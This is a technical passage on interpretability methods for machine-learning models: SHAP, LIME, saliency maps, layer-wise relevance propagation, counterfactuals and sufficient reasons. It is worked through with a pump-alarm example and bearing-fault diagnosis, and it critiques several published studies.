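The fitted numbers are the Shapley values if step 2 includes every coalition, and estimates of them otherwise. For the pump with the healthy baseline, the fit must give 10 at (0,0) and 80 at (1,1), and the numbers that best fit the two coalitions in between are again 40 and 30. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.05, and a coalition of ten has a weight of about a millionth. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that, for two decision trees, regression gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over a sample of orders.

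Most of the computation goes into running the model. The Python package SHAP uses 2*M* + 2,048 coalitions by default for *M* features, or 2,088 for 20 features. With 100 background rows, one explanation requires 208,800 model outputs. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values for up to eight features and, beyond that, mixes exact calculation with sampling.

Models made of decision trees allow a much faster method. Lundberg and colleagues start from a simple way to find *W*(*S*) for one tree. The procedure works down from the top question. When a question concerns a present feature, it follows the branch that the input takes. When a question concerns an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went down it. It then adds up the weighted outputs at the end points.

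Repeating this for every coalition would take time proportional to *TL*2ᴹ for *T* trees with at most *L* end points each. TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree once, tracking the proportion of coalitions of each size that would reach the current branch. It tracks the sizes separately because the Shapley formula weights them differently. At each end point, it uses these proportions to credit the features on the path. This takes time proportional to *TLD*², where *D* is the depth of the trees. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

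This version, called path-dependent TreeSHAP, is neither fully interventional nor fully conditional. In the plant with 1,000 pumps from the previous section, 900 pumps have normal readings and only 5 have both readings high. Two trees can reproduce the pump table exactly, one splitting first on vibration and the other on temperature. At (1,1), path-dependent TreeSHAP gives 39.7 and 28.5 for the first tree and 37.4 and 30.9 for the second, although both trees always make the same predictions. Interventional TreeSHAP, which uses a background set instead of the branch counts, gives 38.7 and 29.5 for both trees.

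For neural networks there are approximations such as DeepSHAP, which passes contributions backwards through the layers and belongs with the gradient methods.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is slightly older than SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted to explain any classifier by fitting a small readable model around one input. The steps are:

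1. Describe the input by parts that are present or absent, such as words in a text or patches in an image.
2. Create many variants by removing parts at random, for instance by greying out patches.
3. Run the black box on each variant.
4. Weight each variant by exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and *σ* is the kernel width.
5. Select *K* parts with the lasso, a regression that favours few features, and fit a linear model to them by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the explanation.

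The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the number of variants and the speed of the black box. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, while an image network took about 10 minutes.

For the pump, removing a part can mean returning a reading to normal. With only four states, sampling is unnecessary. A linear fit that gives all four equal weight has slopes of 40 and 30, the same as the Shapley values. But it predicts a risk of 70% at (1,1) instead of the actual 80%, because a sum of two separate effects can't reproduce the interaction. KernelSHAP forces the fit to be right at (1,1), but it puts the risk at 50% for (1,0) and 40% for (0,1), when the true figures are 30% and 20%.

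The kernel width also changes the slopes. In the next table, a sample with one reading changed is at a distance of 1 from the original, and a sample with both changed is at a distance of √2.

| Kernel width *σ* | Vibration | Temperature | Fitted risk at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large (equal weights) | 40 | 30 | 70% |
| 1 | 49 | 39 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 49 | 80% |

As the kernel's width shrinks, the slopes approach 60 and 50, the effects of returning each reading to normal on its own. A narrow kernel is therefore better for an operator who wants to know what a single change would do, though its slopes no longer add up to the 70-point rise. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME because users choose the kernel by rule of thumb and the result can violate the properties that single out Shapley values, but this matters only to someone who wants those properties.

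Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear model if the black box is strongly curved even close to the input. They suggest measuring and reporting the linear model's fit on the variants, which would reveal the 10-point error above. They also consider LIME fairly robust to random sampling because distant variants get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. An engineer can check how much the sampling matters for a particular model by running LIME several times with different random seeds.

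Such explanations can still reveal faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. Anyone could check this by looking up the word in the data, so the discovery did not depend on exact coefficients.

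### Summaries of the whole model

A developer may also want to know which features matter over all inputs. The simplest method is to compute SHAP values for many predictions and average their absolute values. Permutation importance instead shuffles one feature's column in the test data, so that each pump gets another pump's vibration reading, and measures how much the model's error grows. Partial dependence sets a feature to one value for every pump, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve.

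For the plant with 1,000 pumps, the results are as follows. The SHAP values are interventional, with all 1,000 pumps as background.

| Measure | Vibration | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 0.0065 | 0.0027 |
| Partial dependence, from normal to high | 10.5% to 32.5% | 11.1% to 23.3% |
| For comparison: SHAP values at (1,1) | 38.7 points | 29.5 points |

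In all three summaries, vibration is about twice as important as temperature. Temperature matters nearly as much as vibration for the five pumps that set off the alarm, but five pumps hardly affect an average over 1,000. The partial dependence curve suggests that heat adds 12 points, although it adds 10 for most pumps and 50 for those that vibrate. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommends building the global explanation from the individual ones. In a plot with one dot per pump, the five that set off the alarm would appear far from the rest.

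Like interventional SHAP, shuffling and partial dependence create combinations that may never occur. The accumulated local effects method was designed to limit this. It divides the temperature range into short intervals. For each pump between 60 and 65 °C, it subtracts the model's output at 60 °C from its output at 65 °C, keeping the pump's own vibration reading. It then averages these differences. This never moves a pump far from its real temperature. Adding up the averages across successive intervals gives a curve. For a reading recorded only as normal or high, there is just one interval, so the method has no advantage. Different pumps supply each part of the curve, so it does not describe what would happen to one pump as it heated up.

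Software for tree models often reports gain, the total reduction in error from all the splits on a feature. Lundberg and colleagues use two small trees to show that a feature's share of the gain can fall when its effect on the prediction grows. The first tree returns a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. The second is the same but adds 10 for anyone with a cough. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, cough accounts for 67% of the gain in the first tree but 44% in the second. Its share falls because the second tree splits on cough first, and in these trees the later split gets most of the gain. Counting splits has the same flaw, while mean absolute SHAP values and permutation importance rank the features correctly.

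A related method, SAGE, uses the Shapley formula to divide the model's predictive performance among the features. Sarpong and Commey warn that a high global score does not by itself make a feature a good choice for a smaller model.

### Settings that change the answer

The background set has the largest effect in the pump example, where the attribution at (1,1) can be 40 and 30, or 0 and 50. Advice on choosing it is mostly practical. RDocumentation suggests up to 500 rows of training data, or a single row where a feature has a natural "off" value. For a monitored pump, using healthy pumps of the same type as the background set explains how the pump differs from a healthy one, which is probably what the engineer wants to know. A random sample of training data may include many failing pumps and give a smaller difference.

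The treatment of absent features often depends on a software default. In SHAP's current documentation, the default setting for trees is "auto". In an older version, the default is the interventional method, and the path-dependent method is used if the user supplies no background data. The shapiq package uses the path-dependent method by default. Two engineers can therefore explain the same trees with default settings and get different numbers.

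Shapley values depend on how features are grouped. Suppose the pump has two vibration sensors, and the model treats vibration as high only when both read high. Against the healthy baseline, each of the three features gets 23.3 points, so vibration's total rises from 40 to 46.7 and temperature's falls from 30 to 23.3. Treating the two sensors as one feature restores the original values. Credit shifts in the same way when software condenses one vibration signal into a dozen features but leaves temperature as a single reading.

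Other settings are easier to overlook. By default, SHAP explains a tree model's "raw" output, which for a boosted-tree classifier is usually the logarithm of the odds rather than a percentage. KernelSHAP can apply a penalty that sets small attributions to zero. Seldon's KernelSHAP manual encourages users to try different numbers of coalitions, since using more improves accuracy but takes longer.

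### What a report must state

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a SHAP value reported without its value function is underdetermined. They classify methods by five choices: the value function, the reference, the path from the reference to the input (for gradient methods), the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing contributions back through a network's layers. If two methods differ in these choices, their disagreement reveals little about the model.

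From this they derive a checklist of ten items, here filled in for the alarm in the plant with 1,000 pumps.

| Item | What to report | Pump at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | model and output explained | the pump table; risk in percent, not the alarm |
| R2 | features, grouping and display | two readings, ungrouped; signed values |
| R3 | baseline or background set | all 1,000 recorded pumps |
| R4 | value function or distribution of altered inputs | interventional |
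| R5 | path or choice of coalitions | all four coalitions |
| R6 | axioms met and not met | efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity met |
| R7 | approximation, samples and random seeds | exact, no sampling |
| R8 | sanity check | whether the values change when someone scrambles the four risks |
| R9 | measures of faithfulness and stability | for faithfulness, restoring each reading lowers the risk by 60 and 50, the same order as 38.7 and 29.5 |
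| R10 | known weaknesses in this setting | splits a 40-point interaction; only five such pumps on record |

The first five items largely determine which quantity the numbers estimate, so readers can't check a report that omits them. The last three concern whether the numbers are credible, and they take more work. Sarpong and Commey's example is an interventional TreeSHAP report on a credit model with 14 features and 1,000 reference samples. Under R10, the report states that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the method may understate their joint effect.

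The list is their proposal, not an agreed standard. It omits the software's name and version, which a report should also include because an engineer who repeats the analysis after an update may get a different default for R4.

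## Heatmaps for images and sensor signals

KernelSHAP is slow even with 20 features, and a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. For a deep network, working backwards from the output through the network's arithmetic is much faster. The result is usually a heatmap, also called a saliency map, in which colour shows the attribution of each point of the input.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

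The gradient measures how fast the output changes with each input. Software for training networks already computes gradients, so it can find them for all inputs in one backward pass. For the pump, let *v* and *t* take any value from 0 to 1 in the formula *f* = 10 + 20*v* + 10*t* + 40*vt*. The gradient is then 20 + 40*t* for vibration and 10 + 40*v* for temperature. At (1,1), these are 60 and 50, which add up to 110, although the risk is only 70 points above that of a healthy pump.

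A gradient can also miss an important feature altogether. Suppose a network's risk rises by one point per degree from 60 to 80 °C and then levels off. At 90 °C the gradient is zero, although heat has added 20 points. Integrated gradients avoid this problem, known as saturation, by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *x̄* to the input *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x̄ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x̄* + *α*(*x* − *x̄*)) / ∂*xᵢ*] d*α*

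From 60 to 90 °C the average gradient is 2/3, and multiplying it by 30 degrees gives the missing 20 points. For the pump with baseline (0,0), both readings equal *α* along the line. Vibration gets ∫(20 + 40*α*)d*α* = 40 and temperature gets ∫(10 + 40*α*)d*α* = 30. Their sum, 70, equals the difference between the output and the baseline's output. This property is called completeness. The Shapley values are also 40 and 30. The two methods agree for any formula built only from products of different features, but they can differ for a neural network.

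Software replaces the integral with a sum. With ten steps and the gradient taken at the end of each, the pump's attributions are 42 and 32, a total of 74. With 100 steps the total is 70.4. A user can tell whether there are enough steps from the gap between the total and the change in the model's output from the baseline to the input. The baseline needs as much care as it does for Shapley values. If it is a black image, the formula multiplies every black pixel's gradient by zero, so a black crack in a weld gets no attribution. A photograph of a sound weld would be a better baseline.

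Gradient maps of photographs often look speckled. SmoothGrad makes them clearer by adding random noise to several copies of the input and averaging their maps.

### Grad-CAM

An image network contains convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM works on the last of these layers, in three steps:

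1. For each feature map *Aₖ*, compute the gradient of the class score at every grid cell and average these gradients to get a weight *wₖ*.
2. Add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero: max(0, Σ *wₖAₖ*).
3. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

Suppose one filter responds to thin dark lines and has a weight of 0.5 for the class "cracked weld", while another responds to bright spatter and has a weight of −0.2. A cell where the filters output 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where they output 0 and 5 gets −1, which becomes zero, so the heatmap doesn't show the evidence against a crack.

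Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Such a map can show roughly where a crack is but can't trace it. Several variants address other limits. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), Grad-CAM++ handles several objects of the same class better, and ODAM makes a separate map for each object that a detector finds, which would suit a photograph with several defects.

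### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share in turn until it reaches the inputs. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, give the general rule as

*Rᵢ* = Σⱼ (*zᵢⱼ* / Σᵢ *zᵢⱼ*) × *Rⱼ*

where *Rⱼ* is the relevance of neuron *j* and *zᵢⱼ* is what neuron *i* in the layer below contributed to it, usually its output times a weight. The fractions for each *j* add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This is the conservation rule.

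A network with one hidden neuron *h* can reproduce the pump table:

*f* = 10 + 20*v* + 10*t* + 40*h*, with *h* = max(0, *v* + *t* − 1)

At (1,1), *h* is 1, and LRP divides the output of 80 into 10 for the constant, 20 for vibration, 10 for temperature and 40 for *h*. It must then divide the 40 among the inputs to *h*. Since *h* = 1 + 1 − 1, the basic rule gives 40 to each reading and −40 to the constant −1. Vibration ends with 60, temperature with 50 and the constants with −30. Another common rule, *z*⁺, counts only positive contributions, so it gives each reading half of the 40. Vibration then ends with 40, temperature with 30 and the constants with 10. Both results add up to 80, so conservation is not enough to tell which is right.

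The basic rule's values, 60 and 50, each equal an input multiplied by its gradient. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that this holds for many ordinary networks, whose neurons, like *h*, replace negative values with zero.

Captum, an open-source library for the PyTorch framework, provides all the methods above. Vielhaben and colleagues used Zennit, a package for LRP and related methods.

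### Scrambling the network's weights

An edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained network, can outline a crack as convincingly as a heatmap does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. If the map depends on what the network has learned, it should change.

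Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the rank correlation between the signed values of the original and new maps fell to zero almost at once. A person judging by eye could have mistaken the randomised network's map for a good explanation.

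Sixt and colleagues found the same fault in several forms of LRP, including the *z*⁺ rule. With that rule, a network's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical, because the rule passes on only positive fractions and repeated mixing evens them out. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 60% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40% to the second, and the second neuron does the reverse. If one class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and the other class with all of it on the second, the splits are 60/40 and 40/60 after one layer, and 50.4/49.6 and 49.6/50.4 after three. The basic LRP rule does not have this problem because it keeps negative contributions. DeepLIFT, a related method that measures differences from a baseline, does not have it either.

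Yona and Greenfeld later disputed how much the test proves. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), they pointed out that if a picture contains a single object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, so similar maps for trained and random networks need not be the method's fault. They built pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked that photograph for the trained network and both for the random one. Their evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that the test's outcome depends on the task.

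Binder, Weber and colleagues, some of whom helped to develop LRP, raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). First, a map of pure random noise does extremely well on the test, because it resembles no other map. Second, randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake unmarked both before and after randomisation. They also used one of several other tests of faithfulness, which covers up the marked regions and measures the effect on the output, and found that guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did better than plain gradients.

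They do not dispute that a good map should depend on the network's weights. Their objections are reasons not to rank methods by this test, but they hardly justify a map that stays the same when the last layer is randomized, since that layer determines the class. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a more favourable interpretation, that such maps represent the information used in the decision rather than a score for each pixel. Even so, a developer who wants to know why the network chose one class over another needs a map that differs between the two classes.

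Researchers still use the test. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, applied it to 40 images of apple leaves. When the authors randomised only the final classifier, the new maps correlated with the originals at 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad had located the diseased spots better, but the authors warn that much of its map comes from the structure of the image. An engineer can run the same check on an inspection network in an afternoon and will learn more from it than from a result on someone else's network.

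### From milliseconds to frequencies

A person can usually recognise what a heatmap marks in a photograph, but a highlighted millisecond in a vibration recording means little to an engineer, who needs to know how often a pattern repeats. Motor current is no easier to interpret, since a broken rotor bar in a motor on a 50 Hz supply may add weak components at 48 and 52 Hz that nobody could see in the waveform.

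Vielhaben and colleagues therefore assign relevance to frequencies. They place two steps in front of the trained network. The first, a Fourier transform, rewrites the signal as a sum of waves, and the second turns the waves back into the original signal. The network's output stays the same, but LRP can now trace relevance back to the waves. It divides the relevance of each moment among them in proportion to what each adds to the signal at that moment. If one wave adds 3 and another adds 1 to a value of 4, they get three quarters and one quarter of the relevance.

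They tested this on artificial signals, with a network that had to detect which of four frequencies were present. Since its accuracy was 99.9%, they assumed that it used exactly those frequencies. LRP placed 94% of the positive relevance on them, and plain gradients placed 51%. When the signals contained much more noise, these shares fell to 80% and 46%. Integrated gradients did exactly as well as LRP, probably because this small network was almost linear, so the test doesn't show which of the two is better for a deep network.

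The method also exposed a fault that was hard to see in the waveform. The researchers added noise to recordings of the spoken word "zero" and trained a network to recognise digits. The network then classified 98% of recordings with this noise as zero, whatever the speaker had said. The relevance was spread fairly evenly over time but concentrated at frequencies below 50 Hz, where the noise was. A factory could create the same fault by recording all its damaged bearings on one noisy test rig.

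Other methods hide parts of the spectrum and observe how the output changes. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) reports that one of them, FreqRISE, works with any model but needs many samples and often gives noisy maps. FLEXtime learns which frequency bands to keep, but it assumes that the signal's frequency content does not change over time.

### What a convincing map of a bearing contains

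Bearings suit this approach because geometry fixes their defect frequencies. When a ball rolls over a pit in the outer ring, it causes a small impact. For *n* balls of diameter *d*, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter *D*, the number of impacts per second is

*f*_outer = (*n*/2) × *f*_shaft × (1 − (*d*/*D*) cos *θ*)

where *θ* is the contact angle, which is zero in a simple ball bearing. A much-used test bearing from Case Western Reserve University has nine balls with *d* = 7.94 mm and *D* = 39.04 mm. At 1,796 revolutions per minute the shaft turns 29.93 times a second, so *f*_outer = 4.5 × 29.93 × 0.797 = 107.3 Hz. For a pit in the inner ring the minus sign becomes a plus, which gives 162.1 Hz.

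The raw spectrum may contain very little at 107.3 Hz, because each impact makes the metal ring at a much higher frequency. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) describes a recording from this bearing with 73.9% of its energy between 3,000 and 6,000 Hz and only 0.2% below 500 Hz. Engineers therefore trace the outline of the ringing, called the envelope, and compute the envelope's spectrum. For the same recording, this spectrum has clear peaks at about 107.3 Hz and twice that frequency.

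A convincing relevance map would contain the following:

| Where to look | Pit in the outer ring | Pit in the inner ring |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope spectrum | 107.3, 214.6 and 321.9 Hz | 162.1 Hz, with smaller peaks at 132.2 and 192.0 Hz |
| Raw spectrum | lines 107.3 Hz apart among the high frequencies | lines 162.1 Hz apart, each with smaller lines 29.9 Hz to either side |
| Envelope spectrum at half the shaft speed | 53.7 Hz and its multiples | 81.0 Hz and its multiples |

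The smaller peaks appear because an inner-ring pit turns with the shaft and strikes harder on the loaded side. The last row is the most useful check, since relevance that stays at 107.3 Hz when the shaft slows down can't come from the bearing's geometry. If a network takes the raw waveform, its relevance should look like the second row. The method of Vielhaben and colleagues can't transfer this relevance directly to the envelope spectrum, because the method needs a reversible transformation and computing the envelope removes the ringing.

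Engineers can also train a network to output the fault frequency alongside its diagnosis. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) reports average errors of 1.26 Hz for outer-ring faults (true frequency 76.32 Hz) and 12.35 Hz for inner-ring faults (123.68 Hz). They can compare the output with the bearing's data sheet. However, if all recordings come from one shaft speed, a network could learn to output 76.32 Hz for every outer-ring fault without finding it in the signal. Training at several speeds makes that shortcut less effective.

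### LRP applied to bearing life

In *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, Razzaq and Zhao (2025) trained a network to predict how long a bearing will last, using recordings of bearings that ran to failure on two laboratory rigs. The network receives the horizontal vibration as a picture of the waveform and the vertical vibration as seven numbers, including its energy, dominant frequency and standard deviation. LRP divides each prediction among the pixels and the seven numbers.

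In the example heatmaps, most of the relevance falls on peaks and fluctuations of the waveform. Among the seven numbers, standard deviation has the largest share of the relevance for both rigs. Razzaq and Zhao infer that the network relies on "meaningful and physically relevant features" and is therefore more trustworthy.

The heatmaps support a narrower conclusion. Standard deviation measures the overall strength of the vibration, which grows as a bearing wears but also when a shaft is out of balance. The energy and dominant frequency cover only the range from a third of the operating frequency to three times it, which excludes the outer-ring frequency calculated above, 3.58 times the shaft speed. Razzaq and Zhao did not compare the relevance with defect frequencies and report no test with random weights.

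The study's version of LRP also simplifies some layers. In the part of the network that tracks changes over time, the fractions depend only on the sizes of the weights, so they are the same for every signal. Elsewhere, one of the published rules multiplies a neuron's relevance by its output, which breaks conservation unless the output is 1. The study shows that LRP can be run on a complicated network for predicting bearing life, but whether the heatmaps are faithful remains untested.

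### Explanations in terms of concepts

Concept-based methods describe a network in terms that engineers already use, such as "rust" or "glare". Suppose a network finds scratches on steel sheets, and an engineer suspects that it reacts to glare from the lamps. A concept activation vector can test this:

1. Collect some photographs with glare and some without.
2. Run them through the network and record the outputs of the neurons in one layer.
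3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The direction from "no glare" to "glare" is the concept activation vector.
4. For each sheet classed as scratched, compute whether the scratch score would rise if the layer's outputs moved a little in that direction.

If the score would rise for 85% of these sheets with the glare vector, but for only about half with a vector from randomly chosen photographs, the network probably treats glare as a sign of scratches. The percentage does not measure how strong the effect is. The photographs also need careful selection, because if all those with glare came from one camera, the vector might represent the camera instead. Captum also includes a tool for this test.

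For sensor signals, Vielhaben and colleagues point out that concept-based explanations still depend on features that are hard to interpret. A set of example waveforms labelled "concept 12" would not help a maintenance crew much, so someone who knows the machine has to choose and name the concepts.

In a concept bottleneck model, one network turns the raw data into scores for named concepts, and a small readable model predicts the outcome from those scores alone. For the pump, a network could convert the raw waveform into *v* and a thermal image into *t*, and the one-line formula would then give the risk. If a technician finds that a loose sensor caused the high *v*, she can set *v* to 0 and see the risk fall from 80% to 20%.

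Someone has to label every concept in the training data, and the model can't use anything that the concepts leave out. Scores between 0 and 1 can also carry hidden information. The network might learn to output 0.93 for old pumps and 0.97 for new ones, and the final model could use the difference even though both scores mean "high vibration". Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 prevents this but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

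## Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons

A counterfactual is a changed input for which the model would have given a different output. It shows an operator what would silence an alarm, which an attribution of 40 points to vibration does not. A sufficient reason is instead a set of feature values that keeps the output the same whatever the other features are.

### The nearest input without an alarm

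At (1,1), where vibration and temperature are both abnormal, the pump's alarm stops if either reading returns to normal. Normal vibration lowers the risk to 20%, and normal temperature lowers it to 30%. Each counterfactual changes one reading, so the two are equally short. An engineer might prefer the first because it leaves a larger margin below the 50% threshold, or the second because cooling is cheaper, but the model does not determine which to choose.

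Most methods treat the search as an optimisation problem, an approach that goes back to work by Wachter and colleagues in 2017. For an input *x*, they look for the *x*′ that minimises

miss(*f*(*x*′)) + *λ*₁ × distance(*x*, *x*′) + *λ*₂ × (features changed) + *λ*₃ × implausibility(*x*′)

The first term is zero when the output is what the user wants. The other terms penalise large changes, changes to many features, and inputs unlike any in the recorded data. The weights *λ* set the trade-off the user accepts between these terms.

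The choice of distance measure can change which counterfactual is nearest. If both readings in the pump formula can take any value from 0 to 1, the risk falls to 50% when vibration alone drops to 0.5 or temperature alone drops to 0.4. If distance is the sum of the two changes, the nearest counterfactual lowers vibration alone. If it is the straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual has vibration at about 0.65 and temperature at 0.75, so the engineer would be told to change both.

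Software can return several counterfactuals and let the user choose. DiCE, an open-source Python library for tabular data, does this and also lets the user hold features fixed or limit their range. With sensor recordings, a search that treats every reading as a separate feature produces jumps that would not occur in a real machine. To avoid this, some methods borrow from recorded examples, while others penalise abrupt changes or alter only selected stretches of the signal.

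### Changes that an engineer can carry out

"With a normal temperature, the model would have put the risk at 30%" is a statement about the model *f*. Putting a wet rag on the temperature sensor would produce that output without changing the pump. Whether cooling the pump would have made it last longer depends on what made it hot, and the model has no information about that.

A useful counterfactual must also describe a change that a person can make. An operator can set a pump's speed but not its age or the weather. Vibration can only be lowered by acting on something else, which may affect other readings. For example, slowing the pump might reduce both vibration and heat, which leads to (0,0) rather than to either of the two short counterfactuals. Finally, a person can only change the future, but a model of wear usually receives a recording of the past.

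### Longer predicted lives for engines and trucks

Counterfactual explanations for predicted lifetimes began with fixed tables of features. *Counterfactual explanation of machine learning survival models* (2020) looked for the nearest case whose mean time to the event differed by a required amount. Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to sensor recordings in *SurvCF(t)*, which they describe as the first method to do so.

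The model is a survival model, so it can also learn from machines that had not yet failed when recording stopped. A recurrent neural network reads a machine's last 20 records and outputs a hazard for each future time bin, which is the chance that the machine fails in that bin if it survives until then. Multiplying the chances of surviving each bin gives a survival curve. The remaining useful life (RUL) is the sum of the survival chances at the start of each bin, multiplied by the bin length. With three bins of 5 cycles and a hazard of 20% in each, the RUL is 5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) = 12.2 cycles.

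The user then asks for a predicted life that is, say, 20% longer. The program searches for a change *η* to the 20 records *X* that minimises

*λ*₁[target − RUL(*X* + *η*)]₊ + *λ*₂‖*η*‖ + *λ*₃‖Δ*η*‖ + *λ*₄[*d*(*X* + *η*) − *d*(*X*)]₊

where [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. The second term keeps the change small, and the third keeps it smooth, since Δ*η* is the difference between one record's change and the next. In the last term, *d* measures how far a recording lies from the training average, so the program pays only for moving further out. It may alter only channels that the user has marked as editable, and only within the range of the training data. Afterwards it restores the altered channels one by one, starting with the least altered, and keeps each restoration if the prediction still meets the target.

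Karazian and colleagues tested this on two simulated jet-engine datasets, C-MAPSS and N-CMAPSS, and on Component X, which contains real records from more than 33,000 Scania trucks. They used a separate outlier detector to check whether each result was plausible.

| Longer life requested | C-MAPSS: target met / plausible | N-CMAPSS: target met / plausible | Component X: target met / plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
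| +5% | 73% / 27% | 92% / 77% | 38% / 95% |
| +20% | 53% / 20% | 77% / 92% | 18% / 95% |
| +50% | 60% / 53% | 0% / 85% | 15% / 95% |

The test sets were small, with about 15 engines, 13 engines and 66 trucks, judging by the reported standard deviations. At +5% on C-MAPSS, 11 engines met the target and 4 had plausible results, so at most 4 of the 15 had both. Karazian and colleagues conclude that plausibility was always above 0.77, but their own C-MAPSS results contradict this. They attribute the failures at high targets on N-CMAPSS to the unrealistic changes these targets would need. There may also be a simpler cause, since the predicted life cannot exceed the number of bins times their width, and a healthy engine may already be close to that limit.

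The plausibility check is also lenient because it uses only each editable channel's average over the 20 records. It can't detect an odd sequence of values or an editable channel that no longer fits the fixed ones. For the trucks, the program could edit eight activity counters but not the histograms that describe operating conditions.

For one truck, the program raised the predicted life from 77.1 to 97.0 cycles by changing three of the eight counters. (The plot's caption gives 92.52, just below the target of 92.57.) This truck was not typical, because at the same +20% target the program changed 92% of the counters on average. The published data identify the counters only by code numbers, so an outsider can't tell what the driver should do differently.

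"Target met" means that the model's prediction rose far enough. Nobody ran an engine or a truck under the changed conditions, and the 20 altered records describe past operation. Karazian and colleagues present the result as guidance for future operation, which assumes that operating a machine differently from now on will have the effect the model predicts for having operated it differently in the past. Rerunning the simulator with changed settings could test part of this assumption for the simulated engines. The method is fast, taking 1 to 2 seconds per machine on an ordinary processor.

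### Values that are enough to fix the output

To find the sufficient reasons for the pump's alarm, we fix some readings at their actual values and check whether the alarm goes off in every state that remains possible. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) apply this method to a decision tree with four features in *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

| Readings fixed at (1,1) | States that remain | Alarm in all of them? |
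|---|---|---|
| none | all four | no |
| vibration | (1,0), (1,1) | no |
| temperature | (0,1), (1,1) | no |
| both | (1,1) | yes |

Only {*v*, *t*} is enough. A sufficient reason must also be minimal, so no member can be dropped. Researchers also call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation or a prime implicant, as *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) explains.

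The counterpart of a sufficient reason is a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features that can change the output if they vary while the rest stay fixed. The pump has two, {*v*} and {*t*}. Unlike a counterfactual, a contrastive explanation includes only the features, not their new values. Each kind determines the other, because a sufficient reason is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. The only minimal set that overlaps with both {*v*} and {*t*} is {*v*, *t*}, so it is the pump's only sufficient reason.

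Nobody can list every state of a larger model, so a program uses a logic solver. It translates the model into constraints. Each path through a tree becomes an if-then statement, and a neuron that outputs max(0, *z*) becomes two linear cases. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with all features fixed.
2. Free one feature and ask the solver for an input that keeps the other fixed values but changes the output.
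3. If the solver finds one, fix the feature again. If it proves that none exists, leave the feature free.
4. Repeat for each remaining feature. Those still fixed at the end are a sufficient reason.

For the pump, freeing vibration lets the solver find (0,1), where there is no alarm, so vibration stays fixed. Freeing temperature lets it find (1,0), where there is also no alarm, so temperature stays fixed too. The proof in step 3 distinguishes this method from tools such as Anchors, which look for similar rules by sampling inputs and can miss a rare exception.

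### The guarantee depends on the domain

Suppose that only (0,0) and (1,1) can physically occur in this plant. If vibration is high, temperature must be high too, so {*v*} alone is a sufficient reason. So is {*t*}, and which one the program returns depends on the order in which it frees the features. The only contrastive explanation is now {*v*, *t*}, because neither reading can change by itself. In the experiments in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), knowledge of which inputs are possible likewise made sufficient reasons substantially shorter and contrastive explanations longer.

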